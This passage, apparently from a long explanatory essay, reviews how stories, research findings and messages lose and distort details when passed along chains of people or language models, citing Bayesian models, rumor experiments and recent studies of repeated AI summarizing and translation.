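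- The languages agree about the object, so the learner finds out nothing and the probability of A stays at 60%.
- The speaker's response fits A. The probability of A rises to (0.95 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4), or 97%.
- The speaker's response fits B. The probability of A falls to (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4), or 7%.

Averaged over these cases, a learner taught by a speaker of A chooses A 76% of the time, and a learner taught by a speaker of B chooses A 36% of the time. After two steps, these figures are 66% and 50%. After five, they are 60% and 59%, so the last learner's language is almost no guide to the first speaker's. This happens because the first speaker's evidence enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner. More data per step would slow the process but not change the end point. The 60% is the share of learners choosing A across many chains,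 and any one chain keeps switching between A and B.

If learners always pick the most likely hypothesis, they choose A every time the evidence is ambiguous, not just 60% of the time. In the same example, this raises the long-run share of A from 60% to 95%. The share would be 95% for any prior between 50% and 95%, so even a slight preference for A would come to dominate. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* likewise finds that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases into strong universal patterns. The effect is weaker when the evidence is clearer. If the languages agreed about only 10% of objects, fewer cases would be ambiguous, and the long-run share of A would be 76%.

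Numbers and sizes can drift in the same way. Xu and Griffiths, in *How memory biases affect information transmission*, applied the theory to serial reproduction, an experiment in which each person in a chain reproduces from memory what the previous person produced. The best guess about a half-remembered size is a weighted average, λx + (1 − λ)μ, where x is the size seen, μ is the average size in past experience, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as memory becomes noisier. The expected distance from μ is therefore multiplied by λ at each step. With λ = 0.8, it shrinks by 89% over ten steps.

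To test this, Xu and Griffiths trained two groups of people on pictures of fish, with an average width of 3.66 cm for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. Eighteen people in each group then reproduced widths from memory, each starting from the previous person's answers. The first person's answers averaged 4.22 cm in one group and 4.21 cm in the other. By the end, the averages were 3.20 cm and 3.68 cm. The groups separated in the direction the theory predicts, but both ended below their training averages, so something besides the training also influenced the result.

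The theory suggests that repeated summaries will drift toward the language model's defaults, because its training plays a role similar to a prior. If the wording leaves a detail open, the model tends to fill in the usual version. This can happen at every step, so an unusual detail has to survive each one to reach the final summary.

A small imbalance between dropping and adding hedges can add up over a chain of summaries. In Griffiths and Kalish's general formula for two states, the long-run share of one state is the rate of entering it divided by the sum of the rates of entering and leaving it. Suppose each step drops a hedge 10% of the time and adds one to an unhedged claim 1% of the time. A claim that began with "may" then has a 37% chance of being hedged after ten steps and a 1 in 11 (9%) chance in the long run.

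Unlike the language learners in this model, who have to guess the rules from a few examples, a summarizer can copy the text in front of it. In Griffiths and Kalish's example, if the languages had nothing in common and speakers never made mistakes, every learner would identify the right language and the prior would have no effect. A clearly stated fact can likewise be copied exactly, without drifting. The theory therefore applies best to content that is vague, compressed or open to more than one reading.

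Experiments with models support only part of the analogy. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used chains to bring out models' priors, but they warn that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed how such a chain can mislead. They gave a model the results of ten coin flips and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100. They then simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted share of heads and gave the model those results next.

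Zhu and Griffiths found that such chains ended with coins that always landed heads or always tails, as if models were biased toward expecting such coins. Cui and Yu offer chance as an alternative explanation. If a model just repeats the proportion it has seen, random variation will eventually produce ten heads or ten tails, after which the chain cannot change. Of many chains that start with seven heads out of ten, 70% will end at all heads, even though the model has no preference.

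To tell the two explanations apart, Cui and Yu varied the starting number. GPT-4o mini's end point depended on the start, as expected from mere repetition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B reached the same distribution from every start, and for the two Claude models it centered on a fair coin. When asked how long a person of a given age would live, all the models tested settled on similar distributions from different starts. The study covered only two tasks and models from 2024, but the same test would work for summaries. If chains from very different sources end up alike, the model's defaults are a likely cause, whereas the end of a single chain shows little about the cause.

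### When every step is the same model

The philosopher David Hume worried about long chains before Laplace did the mathematics. In *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he asks how anyone can still be sure that Julius Caesar existed. The fact passed through many people before it reached the first historian, and was then copied many times. Hume held that belief is a kind of liveliness that an idea takes from an original experience, and that each inference weakens it. Belief in Caesar should therefore fade as the copies multiply, yet Hume thought it absurd that people would ever doubt Caesar's existence while printing continued.

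He answers that the links are all alike, since each depends on the fidelity of printers and copyists. "After we know one we know all of them," he writes, so the mind follows a long chain almost as easily as a short one.

This may explain why people stay confident, but it does not make the copies accurate. The formula s<sup>n</sup> already assumes identical links, and ten links at 0.95 leave 60% whether or not the reader thinks about them. Hume partly concedes this when he says that all history would eventually lose its force if each link were merely probable. His answer assumes that historical evidence starts out as complete proof. The last summary in a chain can read as smoothly as the first, so a reader's confidence may stay high while the probability falls.

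A chain made of copies of one model seems to fit Hume's description better than a line of human scribes does, but the same model can be more reliable on one text than another. When reliability varies between steps, s<sup>n</sup> becomes the product of the separate rates. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.6 leave 55%, with most of the loss coming from the one bad step.

The assumption that errors at each step are independent is a bigger problem. Copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers set in training), so they are likely to treat similar sentences in similar ways. This can reduce the number of facts lost along the chain. In the extreme case, the model always keeps the same 95% of the facts, so it loses 5% at the first step and nothing afterward. After ten steps, 95% of the facts remain, rather than the 60% expected if the losses were independent.

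For alterations, shared habits are more harmful. If a model only changes "may" to "does" and never the reverse, its errors cannot cancel. With p = 0.95, the claim is right 60% of the time after ten steps, compared with 67% if changes in both directions were equally likely, and the figure falls toward zero instead of 50%. Similarly, if each step moves an estimate by one unit, ten moves in random directions typically leave it about three units from its start, while ten in the same direction leave it ten units away.

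Shared errors also make agreement between chains less convincing. Suppose two chains start from the same source, each is right 60% of the time, and both report the same number out of 100 that were equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and random, Laplace's formula for two agreeing chains gives a 99.6% probability that the number is right, because two wrong chains would rarely produce the same wrong number. If the chains err independently but always produce the same default number when they err, the probability is only 69%. If they also err on exactly the same sources, agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 60%.

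Laplace warned that agreement among witnesses is much weaker evidence when those who lie have been able to hear one another. Two copies of a model can produce the same wrong answer without contact, because they had the same training. A different model might be a better check, but only if it makes different mistakes.

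## What happened when people passed on stories and findings?

In experiments since the 1930s, people who passed a story or a description along a chain lost most of its details within a few steps. They also changed much of what they kept, usually to fit what they already knew or believed. In the one experiment here that controlled for length, the chains did the most damage to a study's main conclusion, but a good early summary could help the people who came later.

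### Bartlett and "The War of the Ghosts"

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett made serial reproduction famous with his book *Remembering* (1932). In this method, each person read the previous person's version of a text and wrote it out from memory. Bartlett later credited the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had suggested using a parlor game called Russian Scandal. In the chapter *Experiments on Remembering* (1932, reissued 1995), Bartlett explains that a rumor or a decorative design reaches its final form after many people have changed it in turn. He wanted to see the combined effect of their changes.

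His best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and warriors in canoes ask them to join a raid. One goes along. During the battle, a warrior says the young man has been hit, but he feels nothing and decides the warriors are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

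Bartlett picked the story because it came from a culture very unlike his readers' own, so he expected them to change it a great deal. Their versions grew shorter and lost the strangest details. Readers also rationalized the story, supplying ordinary reasons and connections where the original had none. The ghosts had disappeared by the end of one chain, leaving a plain account of a fight and a death.

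Errors can start with one person's recall. In a sample recall on DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* page, the two men go fishing instead of hunting seals, and their home, Egulac, becomes "Edulac". The man who stays behind gives family ties as his reason, whereas in the original he said that he might be killed and that his relatives did not know where he was. The ghosts, who are the young man's companions in the original, become the enemy, and the next person in a chain could not detect this change.

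People made errors even when they knew the subject well. Bartlett also passed a newspaper report of a cricket match among men who followed the sport closely, and he found "almost every possible error" in their versions. Arguments tended to shrink to "a bald expression of conventional opinion".

In Bartlett's most famous experiments, by contrast, the same person recalled a story several times. Bergman and Roediger note in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* that earlier attempts to replicate the growing errors he found in these experiments had failed. The results for chains are better supported, because later researchers ran similar experiments and again got shorter and less accurate reports. But Bartlett mostly printed sample chains with comments, so his work does not give a rate of loss.

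### Allport and Postman on rumor

The American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman did count details. They became interested in rumors because of the Second World War, when rumors exaggerating the American losses at Pearl Harbor spread so widely that President Roosevelt denied them in a radio speech. They described their experiments in a 1945 paper, which Schramm (1960) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, and in a 1947 book.

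An experimenter projected a picture, such as a battle or a subway scene, and someone described about 20 of its details to a volunteer who could not see the screen. The volunteer repeated the description to a second person, who repeated it to a third, and so on through six or seven people. An audience could compare each version with the picture. More than 40 groups took part, including students, soldiers, police officers and schoolchildren.

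Allport and Postman called the loss of detail "leveling". Across 11 experiments, about 70% of the details disappeared in five or six retellings, even though almost no time passed between hearing and telling. On average, each retelling lost about 20% of the remaining details, but the losses were largest at the start and then slowed. The last two versions were more alike than any earlier pair. Losses would slow in this way if some facts were easier to lose than others, but Allport and Postman also attribute the slowing to people's ability to repeat a report by rote once it has become short.

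They used "sharpening" to describe how the remaining details became more prominent. The unusual word "remonstrating" survived one whole series because it caught each listener's attention, and a single Black man in one picture became "four" or "several". People also moved events into the present. Someone who hears that a man bought black-market chicken last week for $1.50 a pound will usually report that "they are charging" that price. Peters and Chin-Yee found the same shift from a past result to a present fact in AI summaries of research. Listeners also added explanations to confused descriptions. One decided there must have been "an accident" in the subway scene, and later listeners accepted this and built on it.

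The third tendency, "assimilation", is change toward the listener's habits, interests and expectations. People retelling a scene usually said that a Red Cross truck full of explosives carried medical supplies. They also moved a drugstore from the middle of the block to the corner and changed kilometers to miles. Their additions suited the theme. Some people added a chaplain to the battle scene, but nobody added a baseball player. The model that described an airport worker as exhausted made the same kind of addition. These additions are hard to spot because they are what a reader would expect.

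In the best-known picture, a white man held a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with this picture, the razor was in the Black man's hand by the final version. Allport and Postman attributed this to a racial stereotype, though they thought it might reflect a common cliché more than personal hostility. If people had switched the razor between the two men at random, usually no more than half of the final versions would have been wrong, so the result suggests a consistent bias. The paper gives no exact count, so the evidence for this is limited.

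Allport and Postman acknowledged that their experiment differed from everyday rumor in five ways. Speakers had an audience, which made them cautious, and they gave about twice as many details without one. They were also told to be accurate, could not be asked questions, repeated the story immediately, and had no personal stake in it. Allport and Postman argued that every difference except the ban on questions would make laboratory reports more accurate than real rumors, and they concluded that nobody should ever rely on a rumor.

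A test outside the laboratory contradicted Allport and Postman. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumor among people who were unsure what was going on. People passed it on far more often when the issue was important to them, but the researchers found "absolutely no indication of distortion". The rumor's short length may explain part of the difference, since a short rumor has few details to lose and Allport and Postman had also found that people repeat short statements faithfully.

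Another weakness of the laboratory design is that Allport and Postman measured losses against the opening description, so their 70% loss includes details that a single listener would have forgotten anyway.

Other writers later cited the razor result as evidence that stereotypes can make eyewitnesses misperceive or misremember an event. Treadway and McCloskey (1989), in *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance*, object that this claim rests on inaccurate accounts of the study. The people in the chains could not see the picture, so they were not eyewitnesses. Treadway and McCloskey had already discussed in *Cite unseen* (1987) how the eyewitness literature distorted the study.

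### Passing on a health warning

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier let people talk freely and ask questions. They ran 15 chains and analyzed up to ten people in each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was disputed. That person then discussed triclosan with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on, with no time limit. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information through them.

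In one chain, presented as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of them reached the next position, and only three reached the last, all distorted. People along the way added seven more pieces, and two of those also reached the end, so the final message contained five pieces of information.

Across all the chains, the risk of losing a piece of information was high at the first two positions and then settled at about 20% per step. At that rate, about half of the remaining pieces are lost after three more steps. The chance of distortion stayed roughly constant, and the researchers found no significant differences between kinds of information.

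The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the pieces in one chain's first message were missing from another chain's first message. For the tenth messages, the average was 87%. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and a third on environmental damage. If everyone had shared a strong idea of which facts matter, the messages would probably have become more alike.

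The tone of the messages changed more consistently. Two coders marked each sentence as alarming, reassuring or neutral. In the curves the researchers fitted to these counts, alarming sentences fell to about 24% of their starting number by the tenth position, and reassuring ones fell to about 11%. The messages therefore became more alarming on balance as they grew shorter.

Speakers' own views explain some of this. Those who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop reassuring statements and keep or add alarming ones, while some less worried speakers did the reverse. But the correlation was only 0.25, and the researchers measured these views after the conversations, so what a person had just heard could have influenced both their view and their retelling.

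Listeners in turn moved toward the tone of the message. The researchers describe this with the formula

α = α<sub>0</sub> + s(σ − α<sub>0</sub>)

where α<sub>0</sub> is the listener's earlier view of the risk on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the view afterward, σ is the share of alarming statements among those that take a side, and s is the strength of influence. They estimated s at 0.45. Someone who starts at 0.65 and hears a balanced message (σ = 0.5) would move to about 0.58, and would then retell the message from that position.

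Participants started at about 0.65 on average, so they were already rather worried. Almost none of them had heard of triclosan, so the researchers estimated their starting views from questions about chemicals in food and cosmetics. The drift toward alarm may reflect this worry, or people may be more willing to pass on bad news whatever they believe. A comparison group of unworried people would have helped separate the two explanations.

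### Shortening medical abstracts in stages

Unlike any of these experiments, the one by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared the last message with a direct retelling of the same length. It is also the closest to repeated AI summarizing, because the workers condensed a written text that they could reread. Real news coverage rarely allows this comparison. When an article misreports a medical trial, it is often impossible to tell whether the journalist misread the paper or copied another article's mistake.

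The 16 abstracts covered vaccination, breast cancer, heart disease and nutrition. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues told workers to convey the most important information, as if informing another person, and disabled copying and pasting. The researchers then listed the facts in each abstract under four headings: participants, intervention (the treatment or habit under study), outcomes and conclusion. For each summary, three workers graded each fact as fully captured, partly captured, missing or contradicted. The three were not unanimous in about a third of cases, so the researchers reviewed the grades by hand.

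Grading facts catches errors that a search for matching words would miss, and allows graders to overlook trivial errors that the search would count. In the coffee chain, one worker's typing error changed the number of women in the study from 173,141 to 173,131, which hardly matters. The final summary reversed the study's finding, but a word search could miss this because the vocabulary was still familiar.

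Errors accumulated along the chains. At every length, the chained summaries kept fewer of the abstract's key phrases than direct summaries did, and they fully captured fewer facts. They also contradicted the abstract more often, and this gap tended to widen as the texts got shorter. The chained summaries fell furthest behind on outcomes and conclusions. The study's introduction gives a gap of about 25 percentage points for correct conclusions, while the detailed results give the gap for fully captured conclusions only as greater than 15.

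The next table breaks down the fully captured facts by kind. For example, 38% of the facts that the 500-character chained summaries fully captured were about participants.

| Kind of fact | Chained, 500 characters | Direct, 500 characters | Chained, 64 characters | Direct, 64 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 38% | 35% | 29% | 14% |
| Intervention | 34% | 33% | 50% | 52% |
| Outcomes | 17% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
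| Conclusion | 10% | 14% | 4% | 13% |

When space was very short, people who had read the whole abstract cut details about participants and gave a larger share of the text to the conclusion. People at the end of a chain did the opposite. They had only a 125-character text to work from, so they may have had little idea of what the study was for. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call this "tunnel vision", in which less important details often move to the front.

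Some conclusions were missing because an earlier summary had left them out. But even when the previous summary still contained the conclusion, the next one was less likely to include it than a summary written directly from the abstract. The full abstract seems to help readers understand the conclusion as well as find it.

Words also lasted better than meanings. A key phrase that had survived several steps became more likely to survive the next one, as in the leveling curve for rumors, while a fact became less likely to survive. Someone who checks a late summary by looking for the original's key terms may therefore overestimate its accuracy. In the fictional nap study, for example, the 18% stayed the same while what it measured changed.

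Workers who scored well on a quiz about the medical topic lost significantly fewer facts than low scorers when both summarized the original abstract. In the chains, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many facts they lost. This is probably because earlier workers had already introduced errors or dropped details, and a knowledgeable worker who sees only the resulting summary can do little to correct or restore them.

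### How a good summary can help the next one

When workers received the one summary, out of eight from the previous step, that fully captured the most facts, their own summaries matched or beat the average direct summary on most kinds of facts.

This seems to conflict with the rule that rewriting cannot add information about a source. But the rule limits what a text contains, and a tired or inexperienced reader may take in much less. A good summary by someone with a similar level of knowledge has already picked out the main points and explained them in simpler words.

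Suppose a worker who summarizes the abstract directly keeps 50% of its important facts. If a very good intermediate summary keeps 90% of them, and is easy enough to work from that the next worker keeps 70% of what it contains, 63% of the original facts survive. At the same rate, a poor intermediate summary that kept only 50% would leave the worker with 35%. These figures are invented, but in the experiment, too, workers who received the worst summaries did much worse than those who received the best.

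This benefit calls for caution because the researchers picked the best summaries after grading all eight, but compared the results with an average of the direct ones. A writer in a real chain would first have to identify the best intermediate summary, and the same effort might have produced a better direct summary. The benefit was also limited to secondary facts. The original was still the better source for the conclusion and the main statement of what the researchers had tested.

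### Differences between people and models

Bartlett's readers and the volunteers in the rumor experiments had to rely on memory, so forgetting probably caused much of the information loss. A language model has its input available while it writes, which removes that source of error. But the workers in Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' study could also look back at the text, and they still distorted the conclusions as they passed them along.

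People also want to interest their listeners, and a frightening side effect of triclosan makes better conversation than a statement that the chemical is well controlled. A model has no such wish, but training on human ratings could have a similar result if raters prefer confident, striking answers.

The largest difference between human and AI chains may be that each person brings a different starting view. In Moussaïd and colleagues' experiment, some speakers made the message more alarming and others made it more reassuring, so their changes partly offset one another. Copies of one model have the same tendencies. The closest human parallel is a computer simulation by Moussaïd and colleagues, in which giving everyone in the chain the same starting view made the amplification stronger. When all the simulated people were highly worried, a perfectly balanced message soon became alarming. It eventually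 matched their starting view and no longer changed anyone's opinion.

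## What happens when language models pass text to one another?

When language models pass a text along a chain, it usually loses details and its tone shifts toward the models' usual tone, often within the first few steps. How much changes depends on the task and the model. When researchers asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass on the important parts of a news story, about a third of the tracked details survived 100 steps. When a strong 2026 model was asked to pass on everything, at least 97% of the facts survived six steps.

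Early work compared chains of models with chains of people. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) found that both favor much the same content, including gender stereotypes, threats and negative information, according to *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024). Later experiments measured how far the text moves from its source. In one, negative feelings in the text tended to fade.

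### Which details survive

Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details in it. They gave the article to a copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash with the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." A fresh copy then received only the first copy's message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran 100 of these chains.

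On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. About two thirds were lost by step 20, and the count then stayed almost level, as it does when some details in a text last and others are easily lost. A final instruction to share the text with a human reader restored almost none of the lost details.

The table gives the half-life of each kind of detail, meaning the number of steps it took for half the details of that kind to disappear.

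| Kind of detail | Number in the article | Half-life in steps | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place name | 1 | over 100 | 100% |
| Organization | 1 | over 100 | 50% |
| Money and quantities | 4 | over 100 | over 50% |
| Dates | 4 | 7–57 | 35% |
| Vote count | 1 | 7–57 | 30% |
| Names of people | 3 | 7–57 | 25–50% |
| Percentages, quotes, duration | 7 | 1–3 | under 25% |
| Claims and hedges | 5 | 1 | under 25% |

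Some rows are based on only one or two examples. The only place name was Riverside, and a summary could hardly leave out the city that was paying for the libraries. A town mentioned in passing might have been dropped. The only two hedges were a warning that the budget was "likely to increase" and a remark that the mayor "acknowledged concerns".

A half-life of one step also means that the first summary removed about half of the hedges and claims, so summarizing it again did not cause that part of the loss.

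Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the process as compression without substitution, in which the model deletes details without replacing them, but one of their own final texts does not fit this description. The original article said that a 2019 parks project had exceeded its budget by 40%, whereas the final text says that the library project itself faces "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". A count of surviving details would still include the 40%, even though it now refers to a different project. One councilman's opinion that the timeline was unrealistic also became "a high probability of schedule delays", and a January start date became January 2024, although the article gave no year.

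The text changed more in a chain that began with a social media post. The writer was leaving a job on March 15 and moving to Seattle. In the final text, March 15 is the first day of the new job, and the writer wants housing in one of three named areas and insists on living near a light rail line. The model invented the areas and the rail line. The post had 37 words and the final text has 60, so repeated summarizing can make a text longer.

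### Certainty and tone drift toward defaults

In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight. The most cautious called the connection "speculative", and the most extreme called weight loss a "biological certainty". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, the averages for all ten were within 0.6 points of one another, near 4.4. The cautious texts had gained up to 1.8 points, and the assertive ones had lost up to 2.6. Judged by Cui and Yu's test of varied starting points, the model's defaults probably caused this convergence.

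The overconfident sweetener texts became more cautious, which seems to conflict with the result for the news story. Hedges were among the first things lost from that story, which suggests that chains make claims sound more certain.

In the news story, Ghafouri and Ferrara checked whether particular hedges survived, and they counted a hedge as lost even if its claim had disappeared too. Claims disappeared as quickly as hedges did, so some of the lost hedges probably left no overconfident statement behind. In the sweetener experiment, they instead scored the tone of the remaining text. Chains therefore do not always make text sound more certain. They would probably make a cautious medical abstract sound more certain and a boastful advertisement sound less certain.

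A text can overstate a claim even when its overall tone is moderate. One of the cautious texts originally said that people's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". Its final version still describes the effect on weight as inconclusive, but it says the calories saved are "typically offset by compensatory eating habits", which turns a vague possibility into the usual outcome.

An attractor is a form that texts drift toward under repeated rewriting, whatever they looked like at the start. Perez and colleagues looked for attractors in toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. They passed 20 human-written texts through 50 steps of six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. The models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it.

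For each model, task and property, they fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

The final text still depends on the original when the line's slope, s, is close to 1, but all texts end up alike when s is close to 0. Applying the line repeatedly leads to I / (1 − s), the attractor's position, where I is the line's intercept. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. In an invented example, positivity runs from −1 to 1, with I = 0.3 and s = 0.4. Texts that start at −0.8 and 0.8 would reach −0.02 and 0.62 after 50 steps, and both would approach 0.5 if the chain continued.

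Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell almost to zero. Attraction was generally stronger when the instructions were more open. It was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. This makes sense, because open instructions leave more room for a model's own tendencies to shape the text.

Those habits differ between models. Texts grew shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model, but longer with GPT-4o mini and Mixtral. The sharp shortening in the library story may therefore be partly specific to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Training also makes a difference, as versions of two models trained to follow instructions drifted toward shorter and more difficult texts than versions without that training.

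A single-step test can also favor a model that does worse over many steps. When models wrote new texts inspired by the ones they received, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than the smaller Llama 3 model's after one step, but after nine steps the Llama texts were much less toxic than Mistral's.

The straight line can describe only one end point, but positivity in the Llama 3 chains clustered around two values. The four properties are also weak measures of faithfulness, because a text could keep its tone, difficulty and length while every fact in it changed.

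Sometimes a chain settles into a harmless loop. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When Qwen2.5-7B always chose the most probable token, it alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama 3.1 8B switched between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins", and the word "we" did not reappear. When the models chose tokens partly at random, they kept producing new sentences for longer. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly, but individual sentences in them did.

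Emotional tone drifted too. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five posts announcing the same new job, each more excited than the last. After 100 steps, the most excited post's rating for excitement had fallen from 6.8 to 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. The second most excited post had fallen from 5.1 to 1.5, below one that started out much milder.

They then wrote posts that each expressed one emotion, and another model judged which of five emotions was strongest in each later version.

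| Original emotion | Same emotion after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After a final rewrite for a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

After 100 steps, the judging model classified 61% of the originally disgusted posts as hopeful. It had to choose one of the five emotions, so this may mean only that the posts had become mildly positive. The original post called the old company a "cesspool" but also mentioned escaping to a new job in Seattle, which reads as a fresh start once the insults are gone.

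Most anxious posts stayed anxious through 100 steps of the chain, but more than half of all the anxious posts became hopeful when the model had to share them with a human reader. This last step, from model to human, deserves separate testing because tests of messages between models would miss the change.

### Arguments turn into lists of topics

In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with a text on how organizations should handle personal data. It presented three viewpoints, on the benefits of wide access, the risks, and public trust, and said every approach has costs. The final text they printed is a numbered list of trade-offs such as "Trust vs. Effectiveness". It no longer mentions that different people hold different views.

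On average, only 0.9 of the three viewpoints remained, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. This count depends on keywords, so it may miss ideas that the model reworded. The printed list still touches on benefits, risks and trust. The share of texts that acknowledged trade-offs fell from 100% to 59%. The texts became only slightly more partisan, from 1.0 to 1.9 on a five-point scale of advocacy.

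Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested competing arguments on two political questions: whether to allow apartment buildings in neighborhoods of single-family homes, and whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each text contained two arguments that people tend to find persuasive and two weaker ones. To measure how well each argument survived, they listed eight words or phrases for it and counted how many were still present.

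After 100 steps, 25% of the phrases from the strong arguments remained, compared with 14% from the weak ones. Arguments for and against the proposals kept similar shares, 19% and 20%, so there was little sign of political bias. The weak arguments did worse mainly because of competition from other arguments in the same text. The environmental case for apartments kept 34% of its phrases when it was passed on alone and 14% when it shared a text with the other three arguments.

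Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that chains filter arguments by quality, but their phrase lists may explain much of the gap between strong and weak arguments. The list for free speech contains both "free expression" and "expression", and the list for safety contains both "physical safety" and "safety", so one mention can count twice. The final text they printed for the campus speaker question names all four considerations, calls them a "four-pillar framework" and argues for none of them. The strong arguments may have kept little more than their names, yet by these lists the text would score 25% for each strong argument and 12.5% for each weak one. That difference of 12.5 points is almost as large as the 13 points Ghafouri and Ferrara report for this question.

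### What readers notice

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each kind of text. Some read an original, and others read a version that had gone through 100 steps and a rewrite for human readers.

Readers of the original library story got 81% of their answers right on four factual questions, while readers of the final version got 42% right. Almost none of the second group knew how many jobs the project would create or which councilman had objected, because both facts were missing from their version. They also rated the article lower on whether it gave them enough information to form an opinion, but their support for the project did not differ significantly from the first group's.

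Readers also noticed the loss of balance. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the original text about the campus speaker 6.5 for presenting both sides fairly, and the final version 4.5. The most excited post about a new job had its score for seeming genuine fall from 6.0 to 4.7.

The sweetener texts gave the opposite result. Readers rated the final versions 0.6 to 0.9 points more credible than the originals, and Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that chains can make text look more authoritative while removing substance. But the originals were strange. One said it was "perhaps theoretically possible" to see sweeteners as "vague alternatives to sugar", and the other claimed an "irrefutable fact". Almost any editor would have made them more believable, so the experiment doesn't show that a chain would do the same for an ordinary, well-written article.

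Each comparison also used a single final text, although the researchers had 100 chains to choose from. Another chain might have kept the councilman.

### When models have to keep everything

The researchers told the models to share "the important parts," so some of the losses above are omissions they asked for. A fair test of copying requires telling the models to share everything.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times, with instructions to preserve all the original meaning. The documents were 100 to 200 words long and came from news articles, book summaries and film scripts. Another model checked each new English version against the original, claim by claim. The accuracy score is the share of claims in the new version that the original supports, so it does not count omissions.

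A news article reported that a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated the article into Thai and back. After two rounds, the slabs in the text had become a single slab and the car was only damaged. After ten rounds, a bus was fined $50,000 because a rock had fallen from it. By round 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. The number 50,000 survived throughout, but what it referred to changed.

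The intermediate language made a large difference to how much accuracy fell. For news articles, the table gives the average fall per round in the accuracy score, where 1 is perfect.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| German | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Dutch | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Vietnamese | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Chinese | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Thai | 0.018 | 0.038 |

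These averages are useful for ranking languages but not for predicting the result of a long chain. If the score kept falling by 0.038 per round, it would reach zero after 27 rounds. The averages probably give extra weight to the early rounds, when accuracy fell fastest. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained much less Thai than French.

Using two models in one chain did not cancel out their errors. For French, a random mix of Llama and Mistral did slightly worse than either model alone. For Thai, it did better than Mistral but worse than Llama. Chains with several languages did far worse. After ten rounds through French and Thai with a random mix of Llama and Mistral, only about 6% of the claims still matched the original. Adding Chinese and German lowered this to 5%, while adding a third model, Gemma 2 9B, to the French and Thai chain raised it to 7.5%. Ten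 rounds amount to 30 translations in the French and Thai chains and 50 in the four-language chain.

Translation keeps a text at roughly the same length, so these chains resemble repeated editing more than repeated summarizing. Accuracy also declined without translation, when the same models rephrased 30 English news articles and had to preserve the full meaning. It was still falling at round 100.

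All three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a stronger one can do much better. *Faithful, Not Corrective* used short work briefs with 12 facts each, such as a deadline, a budget and the person in charge. Each model had to pass on the complete brief. After six steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had kept at least 97% of the facts in every format tested, from ordinary prose to structured data. Most of the small loss occurred at the first step. Having the model also decide at each step which part of the brief was most urgent made almost no difference to accuracy. A model with 1.5 billion parameters kept only 61% to 82% of the facts.

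Accurate copying also preserves errors. In chains of the small model, the researcher replaced a correct name with a false one after step 3. The false name remained at step 6 in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Correct names in the unaltered chains remained about as often. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) found that errors can also persist in simulated communities of AI writers without any writer vouching for them.

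The briefs were an easy case for a strong model because they consisted of separate, clearly stated facts and the model had no length limit. A summarizer has to choose what to leave out and reword the rest, which gives its default tendencies more influence. The 97% figure is therefore better evidence about how models forward messages than about how they summarize them.

### The first five steps

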